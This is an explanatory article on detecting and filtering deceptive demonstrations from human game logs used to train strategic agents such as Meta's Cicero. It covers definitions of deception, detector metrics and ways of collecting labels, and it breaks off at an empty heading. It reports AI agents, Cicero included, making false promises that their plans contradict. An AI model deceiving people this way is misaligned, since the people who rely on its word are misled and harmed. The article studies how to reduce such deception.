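# Filtering deceptive demonstrations from human data used to train strategic agents

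## Background: agents that learn from human play containing lies

Strategic agents are AI systems that act, and often talk, among others whose interests partly conflict with their own, as when they haggle over prices, bluff at cards, or play board games with shifting alliances. Developers usually start training such an agent on records of human play, and those records contain lies. In Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers on the eve of the First World War, England might promise to support Germany's move into Belgium, then attack Germany, which relied on the promise. The promise stays in the game log, and a language model trained to write messages from that log learns to write such promises. It may later send one to a real person while the rest of the program prepares an attack. Filtering deceptive demonstrations means finding such examples in the human data and deleting them,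 or changing what the agent learns from them.

In some logs, players have labeled their own lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in Diplomacy, reprints an exchange from a dataset in which players marked each message they sent as true or false. Russia announces a move from Moscow to Warsaw and another from Ukraine to Galicia, and marks both announcements as lies. Their wording doesn't reveal this, because they read like ordinary planning between allies.

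### The rules that matter

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of one power. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright, though most games end in a draw or at a time limit, with a score that depends on the centres held. Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. All players then submit their orders simultaneously, and the rules don't require those orders to match what they said. A unit cannot advance against an equally strong defender, but any unit can add its strength to another, including another player's, so a player who wants to advance generally needs someone else's help.

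The recipient of a promise therefore can't check it until it is too late to react. A researcher with the log can compare the promise with the orders that kept or broke it, because the log contains both.

### Imitation first, reward second

Imitation learning trains a model to predict what a human did or said in the same situation. For messages, each training example pairs a context x (the board, the earlier moves, and the conversation so far) with the message y that a human then wrote. Training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of −log p(y | x) over all examples, which means giving high probability to the words people wrote. A sincere promise and a false one with the same wording and context contribute equally to this sum, because it does not include whether the writer meant what they wrote.

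A model that only predicts text has no plan, so it cannot misrepresent one. A promise it copies from human players becomes false when whatever chooses the agent's moves picks a move that breaks the promise.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent with a numerical reward rather than examples. The agent acts, receives a reward such as a win or a share of the supply centres, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In self-play, the opponents are copies of the agent, so it can practise for millions of games without human players.

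Agents are usually trained by imitation and then RL, because imitation alone tends to produce a mediocre player. Noam Brown, who helped build Meta's Diplomacy agent Cicero, explained on the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans* that most of the available Diplomacy games come from fairly weak players, and that imitation alone does not yield an expert even from giant collections of human chess and Go games. An imitator is also easy to fool. Meta AI's announcement of the agent, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad "we agreed" that the agent will move its unit out of Paris. In human logs, such sentences appear when there really was an agreement, so the imitator may leave Paris even when that is a blunder.

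### Why not leave the humans out?

Training by self-play alone avoids any lies and weak play in human records, and it works for chess, Go and two-player poker. These are two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper that introduced Cicero, that certain self-play algorithms will reach a strategy in such games that nobody can beat on average. The guarantee doesn't hold once a game involves cooperation, even with unlimited computing power, because the agent can settle on habits that work with copies of itself but confuse people.

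Agents that learn to negotiate only with each other have no reason to do it in English. Brown expects them to use "some gibberish robot language", after which the six humans at the table would ally among themselves. Agents trained this way can also learn moves that work badly with humans. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly against several humans in the version without talk, because it had learned expectations about allies that human allies did not share. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes a similar effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. A policy trained with nothing to keep it close to human play drifted away from human conventions and coordinated badly with agents that followed them.

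The common remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from human behaviour. In Cicero's planner each player's modified score has the form

U = u − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected value of the policy π in the game, τ is a policy that imitates humans (the "anchor"), KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the price of departing. With a large λ the agent plays much like the people in the log, and with a small one it chases value.

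Lies in the demonstrations therefore matter beyond the imitation stage. If the penalty applies to messages and the anchor has learned to make false promises, the penalty pulls the agent toward making them throughout RL. An anchor that hasn't learned to lie pulls the agent away from false promises, but the pull may be too weak when lying increases reward.

The less human data an anchor needs, the more demonstrations a filter can discard. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play with and without a KL penalty toward an imitator of human drivers. Against replayed human traffic, the agents trained without human data caused collisions in 2.1% of test scenarios, compared with 0.7% for agents whose anchor was built from 30 minutes of human driving. This suggests that the small dataset left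 after heavy filtering may be enough, but it is weak evidence about negotiation, where an agent has to learn a language of proposals and excuses as well as a few conventions.

### Cicero and its data

Most of what is known about filtering lies at scale comes from Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing agent that Meta announced in November 2022. Its messages are written by a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained first on internet text and then on Diplomacy messages. A planner predicts what the other players will do, chooses Cicero's moves, and gives the dialogue model an "intent", the planned moves of the sender and recipient that the next message should reflect. The planner was trained with reinforcement learning (RL), while the dialogue model learned by imitation. In 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its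 opponents.

Meta licensed the human data from webDiplomacy.net, where people have played Diplomacy casually since 2005. Bakhtin and colleagues count 125,261 games, of which only 40,408 contain dialogue. Those games hold 12,901,662 messages, or about 319 per game. That is too many to check for lies by hand, and the players had not marked their own lies.

### Measuring a detector

Any filter needs a detector, human or automatic, that flags deceptive examples. These detectors are easy to misjudge because lies are rare. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) studied games in which people played alongside Cicero. The human players marked 318 of the 7,395 messages they sent as deliberate lies, about 4.3%. If the share were similar on webDiplomacy, its logs would contain more than half a million lies among some twelve million honest messages.

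The base rate is the share of messages that are lies before filtering. Suppose it is 5%, so 1,000 messages include 50 lies, and a detector flags 60 messages, half of which are lies.

| | Lies | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies (30 of 60, or 50%). Recall is the share of all lies that the detector flags (30 of 50, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of truthful messages that the detector wrongly flags (30 of 950, or 3.2%). F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.55 here. It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

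Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is (30 + 920) / 1,000, or 95%. A detector that never flags anything would have the same accuracy. It would miss all 50 lies but be right about the 950 truthful messages.

The base rate distorts precision too. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The detector from the table has a precision of 95% on a test set that is half lies and half truths, and 50% on the data with 5% lies. On data with 1% lies, its precision would be about 16%. Only the share of lies changes between these cases, so precision measured on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many honest messages a filter will remove from a real log.

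The next model trains on the messages the filter keeps. Deleting the 60 flagged messages, 30 of which are honest, leaves 940 messages, of which 20 (2.1%) are lies.

### What the filter is for

Whether that is a good trade depends on the purpose, and people who filter strategic data have had at least three.

One goal of filtering is to train an honest agent, which does not make promises to people that its own plans contradict. Missed lies then do more harm than false alarms, since each gives the agent another example to copy. A developer might therefore accept many false alarms to catch more lies. *Should I Trust You?* makes a similar choice for a detector that warns human players about suspicious proposals during a game, explicitly aiming for recall rather than F1. Even perfect recall would not guarantee honesty, because an agent trained on sincere promises can still make a sincere promise,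 change its plan, and leave the recipient just as deceived.

Filtering can also clean the labels used to train another model. Suppose a program has to read a message and work out which moves the writer is proposing. The convenient label is the set of orders the writer later entered, but that label is wrong when the message is a lie, such as an offer of support followed by orders to attack. With the lies removed, the program can learn what messages mean. Meta filtered the human data for this purpose, and the dialogue model itself can still train on the lies. A few leftover lies probably do limited harm here, since they are noise among many correct labels.

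The remaining aim is stronger play, even though Diplomacy is famous for backstabbing. Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player on Meta's team, told VICE in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that "Cicero performs better when it doesn't lie" and that the language model had to "overcome the density of human lying in the training data" to become good. Goff said that Cicero performed better even when it openly announced an attack, because a player who admits to attacking is believable when promising not to. Brown said on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Noam Brown* that the team tried to filter lies out of the agent's outgoing messages and found that lying made the bot do worse in the long run. This is plausible because the same seven people deal with each other turn after turn, and an ally who catches a lie can support another player instead.

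However, these are the recollections of people who built the agent, and they gave no figures. The effects of honesty were also hard to separate from those of coherence, because an agent whose messages match its moves both lies less and writes less nonsense, and either could help it win. When expert players rated sample messages for Bakhtin and colleagues, conditioning the dialogue model on the planner's intents raised the share consistent with the agent's plan from 83% to 93%, and the share of notably high quality from 29% to 37%.

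Some lies are worth keeping, though, because a model that predicts what other players will do has to account for people breaking their word. The imitator that could be persuaded to give up Paris had learned too strong a link between claims of agreement and real agreement, and deleting the lies from its data would presumably strengthen that link.

Whether Cicero was honest is disputed. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, reports "premeditated deception" in Cicero's game transcripts, including a commitment that Cicero never intended to keep. In December 2022, when the team answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, Goff had said that Cicero "lied" only by accident, when it changed its plan after sending a message it had meant. Either way, the player who received the message sees a promise followed by an attack.

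## Deciding what counts as a deceptive example

Whether Cicero lied depends partly on what counts as a lie. Anyone filtering human messages also has to choose a definition, because it determines which messages they remove. Researchers have used at least four definitions, based on what the sender believed, what the sender then did, what the sender left out, and what the recipient came to believe.

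### What the sender believed

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues introduced the Diplomacy games with labelled lies in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). They told players that a person typically lies by saying something they know is false in order to deceive the listener. Under this definition, a player who passes on a false rumour in good faith isn't lying.

Read literally, this standard also misses players who deceive without saying anything untrue, as skilled Diplomacy players do. Peskov and colleagues therefore counted strategic omissions as deception. They asked players to mark a long message as a lie if it mixed truth and lies, since the true parts can hide the false ones. The later games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* used an even looser standard. Players also marked hedging about alliances and anything else that felt deceptive to them, so a message labeled a "lie" need not contain a false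 statement.

Intention is harder to establish than falsity. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies a test from causal games, which are diagrams of how each player's choices depend on what they know and affect what others do. Roughly, a player intends an outcome if they would have been content to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Germany promises England support, and England then leaves a border open. Germany intended this if it would have been content not to make the promise had England been certain to leave the border open anyway. A researcher can find out what an artificial agent would have done by rerunning it, but when the data is a log of human play, only the player knows.

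### What the sender then did

A Diplomacy log does contain every player's orders, and these need no mind-reading. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* defines a broken commitment as

BC(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise,

where a is an action that one player promises another and A is the set of final orders the promising player enters that turn. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as promising to carry it out.

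The formula works on any log with messages and orders, as long as the promised action can be extracted from the text. But a player can break a promise without deceit, by changing plans after sending the message or entering the wrong order by accident. Players also invent such accidents. *Should I Trust You?* reprints a message in which a player apologizes for entering some orders and then forgetting to change them, which the player had marked as a lie.

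### What the sender left out

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who asks whether a house is quiet. The house isn't quiet, but the seller replies, perhaps truthfully, that the best bakery in town is five minutes away. A player in Peskov and colleagues' games complained of the same habit in Diplomacy, suggesting that players who say "I've never told you a lie" are in effect admitting to "careful wording and half-truths".

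Everyone in a competitive negotiation leaves things out, so deciding which omissions are deceptive requires a standard for what the sender owed the listener. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides one for AI agents that carry out office tasks and shopping for a user. It distinguishes falsification (a claim that the record contradicts), equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem) and concealment. Concealment requires that the agent already knew a material fact and left it out of a report that implied completeness or otherwise called for the fact. This standard suits an assistant, which owes its user a full report, but Diplomacy players don't owe each other one.

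*Four Bridges* (2026) has a narrower rule that may transfer better. In this multi-agent game, one agent knows which room is deadly. The coding rules separate how much this agent disclosed from whether it steered a particular agent toward the room or endorsed someone else's plan to send an agent there. Endorsing the plan doesn't count as deceptive if the informed agent had already warned about the room. A Diplomacy filter could likewise flag silence about an attack only if the sender had encouraged the move that left the victim exposed.

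### What the recipient came to believe

Abdulhai and colleagues measure the effect on the listener instead. Their "belief misalignment" is

M = (1/n) · (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁)

where φ lists the relevant facts (1 for true, 0 for false), b₀ and bₙ are the listener's confidence in each fact before and after the speaker's n messages, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the gaps. A positive score means that the conversation left the listener further from the truth. A language model estimates the beliefs by reading the dialogue.

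Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.74 for "deceptive regret", which adds up every change in the listener's beliefs whether toward the truth or away from it, and 0.61 for a count of false statements. However, language models wrote all the dialogues, and tasks such as selling a house involve fixed facts. It is less clear what φ should be for a promise about future moves. It could be the sender's plan when they sent the message, which the log doesn't record, or the orders entered later, which the sender may not have foreseen.

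Effects and statements can also come apart. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, from which the buyer wrongly infers many bedrooms. They also describe a lie that happens to correct a mistaken belief. (They left linked facts of this kind out of their experiments.)

*AI Deception*, a 2025 survey that shares its short title with the 2023 one, also defines deception by its effects. A signal counts as deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour, whether or not the signaller intended this. This definition makes sense for assessing harm, but a filter based on it would keep a false promise in the data if nobody believed it, and a model can learn to lie from a failed lie as easily as from a successful one. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition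 that avoids this problem by covering any deliberate attempt to deceive, successful or not.

### One promise, six outcomes

An exchange from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* shows how much these definitions differ. England offers to support a German fleet from the Skagerrak into Sweden, and Germany agrees to make the move. The paper considers what happens if Germany attacks Norway instead, or goes to Denmark to hold off France without telling England. The table adds four more variations.

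| What happens after Germany agrees | Lie by Germany's own belief | Broken commitment | Misleading omission | England's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks Norway, as it had planned all along | Yes | 1 | Yes | Further from truth |
| Germany meant to go to Sweden, but goes to Denmark and doesn't tell England | No | 1 | Yes | Further from truth |
| Germany goes to Denmark after telling England | No | 1 | No | Closer to truth |
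| Germany meant to go to Sweden, but enters the wrong order | No | 1 | No | Further from truth |
| Germany had planned to attack Norway, but thinks better of it and goes to Sweden | Yes | 0 | Yes, at first | Closer to truth |
| Germany goes to Sweden as promised, and hides an attack by another unit | No | 0 | Yes | Mixed |

If φ describes the final orders, the formula gives the last column. Suppose England thinks there is a 50% chance that Germany's fleet will go to Sweden, and the promise raises that estimate to 90%. If the fleet goes elsewhere, the promise has increased England's error from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives a score of +0.4. The score is the same for the planned attack, the silent change of plan and the wrong order.

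In the bottom row, England is right about Sweden, so its error on that fact falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Suppose the friendly exchange also lowers England's estimate of the chance of a second attack from 30% to 10%. The attack is coming, so the error on that fact rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The total error still falls from 1.2 to 1.0, giving a score of −0.2. Adding the errors together is a weakness when the sender chooses which facts to be honest about, because the drop in error from a truthful promise can outweigh the rise from a hidden attack.

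The right definition depends on the filter's purpose. If the aim is to teach a program to identify the moves a message proposes, the broken-commitment test is close to ideal. An innocent change of plan pairs a message with the wrong orders just as a betrayal does, so the filter should remove both.

For an honest agent, the sender's belief matters more, which makes the silent change of plan hard to classify. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* treats it as deception because England may act on the outdated agreement. But Germany's promise was sincere, so an agent learns nothing bad by copying it. The log lacks a later message telling England about Denmark, and filtering can't add one. Zhang and colleagues judge each report against what the agent had observed by then, and they don't count a changed plan as deceptive if the agent reports it faithfully.

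### Bluffs made by moves

Players can mislead without sending any message. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a game in which one player is secretly weak or strong and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent then decides whether to attack. Weakness is rare, so the first player's best policy is to defend every time, and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. A weak player who defends is bluffing, and the bluff meets the test for intention because the player would be content to retreat when weak if the opponent were certain not to attack.

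The psychological definition in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* covers nonverbal deception, so it would include this bluff. For AI agents in games, *Fig* (2026) counts deception only when an agent sustains a false belief or misleading story over several interactions, and excludes ordinary competent play that falls short of this. This narrower definition seems the better default for play logs. The weak player's defence is the same move as the strong player's and involves no statement. Removing it would teach the agent to retreat whenever it is weak, so every opponent would know when to attack.

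### What the lies were about

Broken commitments are the easiest kind of deception to look for in an unlabelled log, so it matters how many lies are of this kind. Of the 17,289 messages in Peskov and colleagues' 12 games, senders marked 842 as lies. *Should I Trust You?* sorted these 842 by keyword, giving priority to words about moves.

| Class | Keywords | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 |
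| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 |
| Other | none of the above | 459 |

The classes add up to 824, not 842, possibly because two digits were swapped. This hardly affects the proportions. About a third of the lies mention a move, and more than half fall under "other", which includes messages as short as "I can settle for survival. Deal."

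Suppose a filter that checks only moves caught all 286 deceptive moves and never flagged a true message. It would still leave 556 lies among 17,003 messages, lowering the share of lies from 4.9% to 3.3%. It cannot catch a false offer of alliance, because forming an alliance is not an order that players can give. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives an example in which a human playing Italy deceives Turkey by warmly agreeing to work together against Austria.

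Sorting lies by keyword is crude and errs in both directions. In one message under "withheld information", the sender claims to be covering Marseilles, Paris and Belgium, which could be checked against the orders. In another, under "deceptive moves", the sender offers to move on Picardy only if the recipient moves on Belgium, so if the recipient doesn't, the sender has broken no promise.

A separate result in *Should I Trust You?* suggests the same thing, however. Its detector, which relies on explicit proposals, missed 61 of the 80 lies in a test sample, and 41 of those 61 contained no proposal that it could extract. A move check would therefore have had nothing to compare for at least half the lies in the sample.

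### Lies that a role requires

Players in Diplomacy may lie but never have to. In Werewolf (also called Mafia), some players are secretly given the role of werewolf. They kill a villager each night and must pass as villagers by day, when everyone votes on whom to eliminate. A werewolf who answers honestly when asked about their role will lose. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies the similar game Among Us, therefore treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes.

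One view is that lying in a game is a skill the agent should learn. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Werewolf agent on 331 games played by 17 experienced players, who also wrote down the reasoning behind their decisions. The training data include tips on how a werewolf can impersonate the Seer, a villager who can check another player's identity at night.

Ye and colleagues did select against some false statements in a later training stage, using a second language model to check whether speeches contradicted themselves or the facts of the game. A werewolf may therefore claim to be the Seer, but shouldn't misreport something everyone saw. Another rule counted a speech as poor if the other players then voted the speaker out, which favours lies that work. The finished agent won seven of ten games as the werewolves against experienced human players, and five of ten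 as the villagers. Deleting lies about roles would have left it with almost no examples of how to play a werewolf.

The opposite answer is that the lies are a fault because the model may be used outside the game. Ye and colleagues started from a general-purpose language model, and a developer could use such a model for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept that deception can be an expected part of a social game, but call it a breach of trust when a user delegates a task and depends on the agent's report. Unlike the werewolf's opponents, a customer haggling with a sales agent has not agreed to play a game that involves lying.

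Each answer seems right for a different product. Filtering out lies about roles would be a mistake for a program that will only play Werewolf, because it needs them. If a model will also negotiate with people, there is good reason not to train it on those lies, or at least to pair them with a clear signal that a game is on. The choice is easier in Diplomacy, because an agent can play every position without lying.

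### How much to remove at once

Once a detector has found a lie, a developer can delete the message, everything the two players said that turn, their whole conversation, or all of the liar's messages. Larger units remove more of the surrounding manipulation, and more honest material with it. If a share b of messages are lies and they occur independently, the share of m-message blocks that contain at least one is

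1 − (1 − b)^m.

With b at 5%, deleting every affected block removes about 23% of 5-message blocks, 64% of 20-message blocks and over 99% of 100-message blocks. Lies cluster in real data, so the actual losses would be smaller, but the formula shows how a rule that sounds moderate can remove nearly all of a dataset.

Deleting only the deceptive messages discards the least data, but it keeps the true statements that made the lies believable. Peskov and colleagues print a conversation of more than 300 messages in which Italy coaches Germany, a beginner. Almost all of Italy's early messages are labeled truthful, and dozens of later ones are lies. A message filter would keep the early advice and remove the later lies. That is probably good for training an honest agent, since the advice is useful whatever Italy's motive was.

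But some deception only shows up across turns. Germany asks Italy to give warning before any move into Tyrolia, and Italy agrees. Italy also says it has an order to move there now and offers to stay out, but Germany tells it to go ahead. Italy marked all of these messages as true. Much later, Germany complains that Italy agreed to warn of unexpected moves and then didn't, citing Tyrolia as an example. The formula for broken commitments can't detect this, because a warning is not an order. Even a reader with the whole conversation might disagree with Germany about whether its earlier permission still applied.

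For this reason, Abdulhai and colleagues argue that deception develops over several turns and that judging single utterances misses it. But deleting whole conversations would discard many honest messages along with the lies, well over a hundred in the Italian case.

Removing players would discard even more data. Peskov and colleagues' 12 games had 84 seats, and players told an average of about ten lies per seat, so a rule that excluded every liar would leave few players. No player marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies, so excluding even the most frequent liar would discard at least four truthful messages for every lie.

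Role games make it easy to filter by player because each player's role can serve as a label. Peskov and colleagues point out that such labels are coarse because they treat a person as always lying or always truthful. In the nine-player Werewolf games that Ye and colleagues used, dropping the three werewolves would remove a third of the players, along with anything true they said.

A developer filtering demonstrations could use the whole conversation to recognize a lie and then delete only the messages that contain it. Zhang and colleagues' approach would allow this, because they assess an agent's entire run but cite each misleading event separately, noting the turn where it happened and whether the agent later corrected it. *Four Bridges* gives one verdict per run, which is enough to compare agents but doesn't identify the messages to remove.

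## Collecting labels from players and annotators

Someone has to apply the developer's chosen definition of deception to real messages. The sender can label messages while writing them, knowing what they intend but not what they will end up doing. The recipient can label messages while reading them, but knows only what is on the board and what other players have told them. An outsider can label the log after the game and read every conversation and order, but has to guess at intentions.

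### The sender, at the moment of writing

Peskov and colleagues collected labels from the players themselves because they thought outside annotators couldn't reliably judge someone else's state of mind. Their players entered moves on Backstabbr, a website for playing Diplomacy, and talked through a bot on the chat platform Discord. The bot held each message until its sender marked it as true or a lie, then passed it to the recipient, who marked whether they believed it. A game could last a month, and players sent an average of about 200 messages each.

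Players could label a message only as truthful or deceptive. People prefer to admit to degrees of deception, but Peskov and colleagues wanted to keep the task as simple as possible. This made some messages awkward to label. Early in one game, the player for Germany explains a silence by saying they were away doing "German things". Italy's player replies that they will give the message a thumbs down, even though they don't think Germany's player meant to deceive.

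The average player had played more than fifty games before and considered themselves better than average at lying. Each player received at least $40 for finishing a game. The winner got another $24, which the survivors shared if the game ended in a draw. A further $10 went to the player with the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender marked as lies and the recipient believed. Peskov and colleagues kept this bonus small to discourage players from marking everything as a lie, and they monitored the games as they ran. If all seven players finished, a game cost at least $314, or about $4.50 for each lie in the dataset.

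Senders marked about 5% of the 17,289 messages as lies. These labels are the best available evidence of intent for Diplomacy, but they depend on senders labeling honestly. Players had little reason to hide a lie from the researchers, and Peskov and colleagues note that online gamers are more willing to revel in their deception than lawyers or users of dating sites. Labeling may still have changed how they played. Players who have to classify every message may lie less, or look for wording that is technically true, while the $10 bonus encourages lying. The dataset can't show how large either effect was, because every message went through the bot.

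The dataset's download page, *Diplomacy*, includes a sample conversation that shows what sender labels add. In 1901 Russia agrees with Turkey to keep the Black Sea demilitarized and marks the agreement as a lie, but Turkey believes it. The next year Turkey asks Russia to withdraw its fleet from the Black Sea. Russia later apologizes for missing the request and says it will move the fleet that turn. An outsider who knew about the first lie would probably suspect the apology too, but Russia marks it as true.

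Nobody can collect sender labels for old logs, because the people who wrote millions of messages on webDiplomacy can't now say which ones they meant. Sender labels are practical only for new games, or for a small set of games that a developer uses to test other methods. Peskov and colleagues also used a less demanding method, a survey after each game that asked players whom they had betrayed and who had betrayed them. The answers identify relationships that involved betrayal, but not the messages that contained the lies.

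### The recipient, on reading the message

In the nine games that Peskov and colleagues used for training models, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies and recipients suspected 566, but these were rarely the same messages.

In the paper's test games, recipients caught 42 of 207 lies, or 20%. This total comes from the paper's breakdown, which lists 10 lies that both the recipients and the best trained model caught and 32 that only the recipients caught. The paper's claim that humans "spot 88.3% of lies" therefore can't be right as a statement about recall.

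The other counts follow from the recipients' F1, which the paper gives as 22.5 on a scale of 100. F1 equals twice the number of lies caught, divided by the number of lies plus the number of messages flagged:

0.225 = (2 × 42) / (207 + flagged).

Recipients therefore flagged about 166 messages, of which about 124 were truthful. The paper reports a total of 2,475 test messages, which is enough to calculate the remaining counts.

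| | Lies | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient suspected a lie | 42 | 124 | 166 |
| Recipient believed it | 165 | 2,144 | 2,309 |
| Total | 207 | 2,268 | 2,475 |

The recipients judged 2,186 messages (42 + 2,144) correctly, an accuracy of 88.3%. A player who believed every message would have scored 91.6%.

Recipient suspicion is close to useless as a filter. Deleting the 166 suspected messages would remove about three honest messages for every lie, and the share of lies would fall only from 8.4% to 7.1%. The best trained model did about as well as the recipients, and in the later games with Cicero, people correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages from other people. Recipients also sometimes left messages unmarked, and old logs contain neither recipient nor sender labels. Old logs do contain the complaints that players wrote after seeing the moves, which are better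 informed than recipient labels because the writer knows what happened.

Recipients were best at spotting lies that were specific or that they could check with someone else. One player denied saying something that Turkey had reported, and the recipient, who could also talk to Turkey, didn't believe the denial. Recipients tended to miss lies in the form of promises of long alliances, lengthy apologies, and stories blaming another country for spreading false information. They also disbelieved some sincere messages, including one from a player who promised to write to nobody else until the two of them had a plan.

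Truth-default theory, which *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarizes, is a general psychological explanation for this credulity. It holds that people assume honesty because most communication is honest, and become suspicious only when something strong disrupts that assumption, such as hidden goals, inconsistencies or warnings from third parties. These are common in Diplomacy, yet players still believed four out of five lies. This may be sensible play, since about 95% of messages were true and a player who doubts every promise can't cooperate with anyone.

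### Are Diplomacy players unusually bad at this?

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged, without special training or equipment, whether others were lying. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognizing 47% of lies and 61% of truths. The most accurate group averaged 73%.

Diplomacy players recognized a smaller share of lies than laboratory judges did, but mostly because they made so few accusations. To separate skill from general suspicion, Bond and DePaulo compared the odds of believing a true statement with the odds of believing a lie, and found that the odds were about 1.5 times higher for true statements. In the test games, the odds were 2,144 to 124 for a true message and 165 to 42 for a lie, a ratio of about 4.4. The players had advantages over most laboratory judges, who typically judged statements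 from strangers that lasted less than a minute.

The laboratory figures would look worse still on a real log. Of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups of judges, 343 saw equal numbers of lies and truths. (*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, examines what follows from this choice.) Suppose people with average laboratory accuracy filtered a log in which 5% of messages were lies. The precision would be

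(0.47 × 0.05) / (0.47 × 0.05 + 0.39 × 0.95) ≈ 6%.

They would throw away 39% of the honest messages, and lies would still make up 4.4% of what remained.

Reading text instead of watching a speaker doesn't seem to explain the poor results. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged written transcripts about as accurately as recordings with sound, and more accurately than silent video. But accuracy from text can be close to chance. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lies in transcripts, participants were right about 35% of the time before getting advice from an AI system, compared with 33% for random guessing.

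Replacing the recipient with an outsider wouldn't help much either, unless the outsider knows something the recipient didn't. Bond and DePaulo found 11 experiments that compared people talking to the possible liar with people who only observed, and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

### An outsider with the whole log

In Diplomacy, an outsider can see the final orders. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of betrayals in Diplomacy logs, gives an example in which Germany proposes a joint campaign. Austria calls it "a perfect plan", thanks Germany warmly, and then launches an attack that Germany didn't expect. Anyone who reads the next set of orders can recognize the betrayal, but they can't be sure when Austria decided on it.

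*Should I Trust You?* used outside reviewers to check a detector on the games that Meta had licensed, which have no sender labels. The reviewers saw the earlier messages and both players' orders, and compared what the sender had committed to with what the sender did. They read only the messages that the detector flagged, so the check is quick but measures only precision, not recall. It also misses any deception that doesn't involve an explicit order.

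*More Victories, Less Cooperation* compared senders' labels with those of outside experts on 1,611 messages that people sent in four of the games with Cicero. The senders had marked 75 of these messages as lies. The experts flagged three of those 75, plus another 13 that the senders had marked as something other than a lie.

Experts and senders gave the same verdict on 95% of the messages, which sounds impressive only because both called nearly everything honest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

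κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of flagging. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here pₒ is 0.947 and pₑ is 0.944, so κ is only about 0.05. The experts were no kinder to the recipients. Of 289 received messages that players suspected, the experts judged five to be lies.

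People often lied about relationships, which don't show up in the orders, so the experts had little evidence of these lies. Some of the 13 extra messages were probably sincere promises that the sender later broke. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports such cases, in which players marked a commitment as truthful but didn't carry it out.

The experts' labels would have barely helped to train an honest agent. Deleting the 16 messages the experts flagged would remove only 3 of the 75 lies and lower the share of lies from 4.7% to 4.5%. The labels are more useful for teaching a program to identify the moves a message proposes, because that training data should also exclude sincere promises that the sender later broke.

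### Agreement between annotators

Outsiders don't always agree with each other either. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), three people read 160 reviews and tried to pick out the fake ones. Their agreement was 0.11 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, and all three tended to believe the reviews.

Annotators agree much more when they have evidence of what the speaker knew or intended. Three people labeled 24 runs of the game in *Four Bridges*, where the log records which agent knew about the deadly room. Each person chose among eight categories and, on average, matched an automatic classifier in 85% of the runs, not corrected for chance. For *DECOR* (2026), a study of deception by language models, two experts labeled 600 scenarios that included the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. Kappa exceeded 0.80 in most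 subject areas but was only 0.554 for replies about education. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in many other ways, but it fits the Diplomacy results, since a log of human play contains no private reasoning.

High agreement can also mislead. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between the two language models that agreed most when judging deception, but warns that this doesn't measure accuracy, because the true labels are unknown. Annotators who all tend to believe people will miss the same lies and still agree with each other. Adding language models to the panel may not fix this. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that even reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were more inclined than people to believe a statement. Several advanced models were good at recognizing truths but poor at recognizing lies.

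### A protocol for labeling a sample

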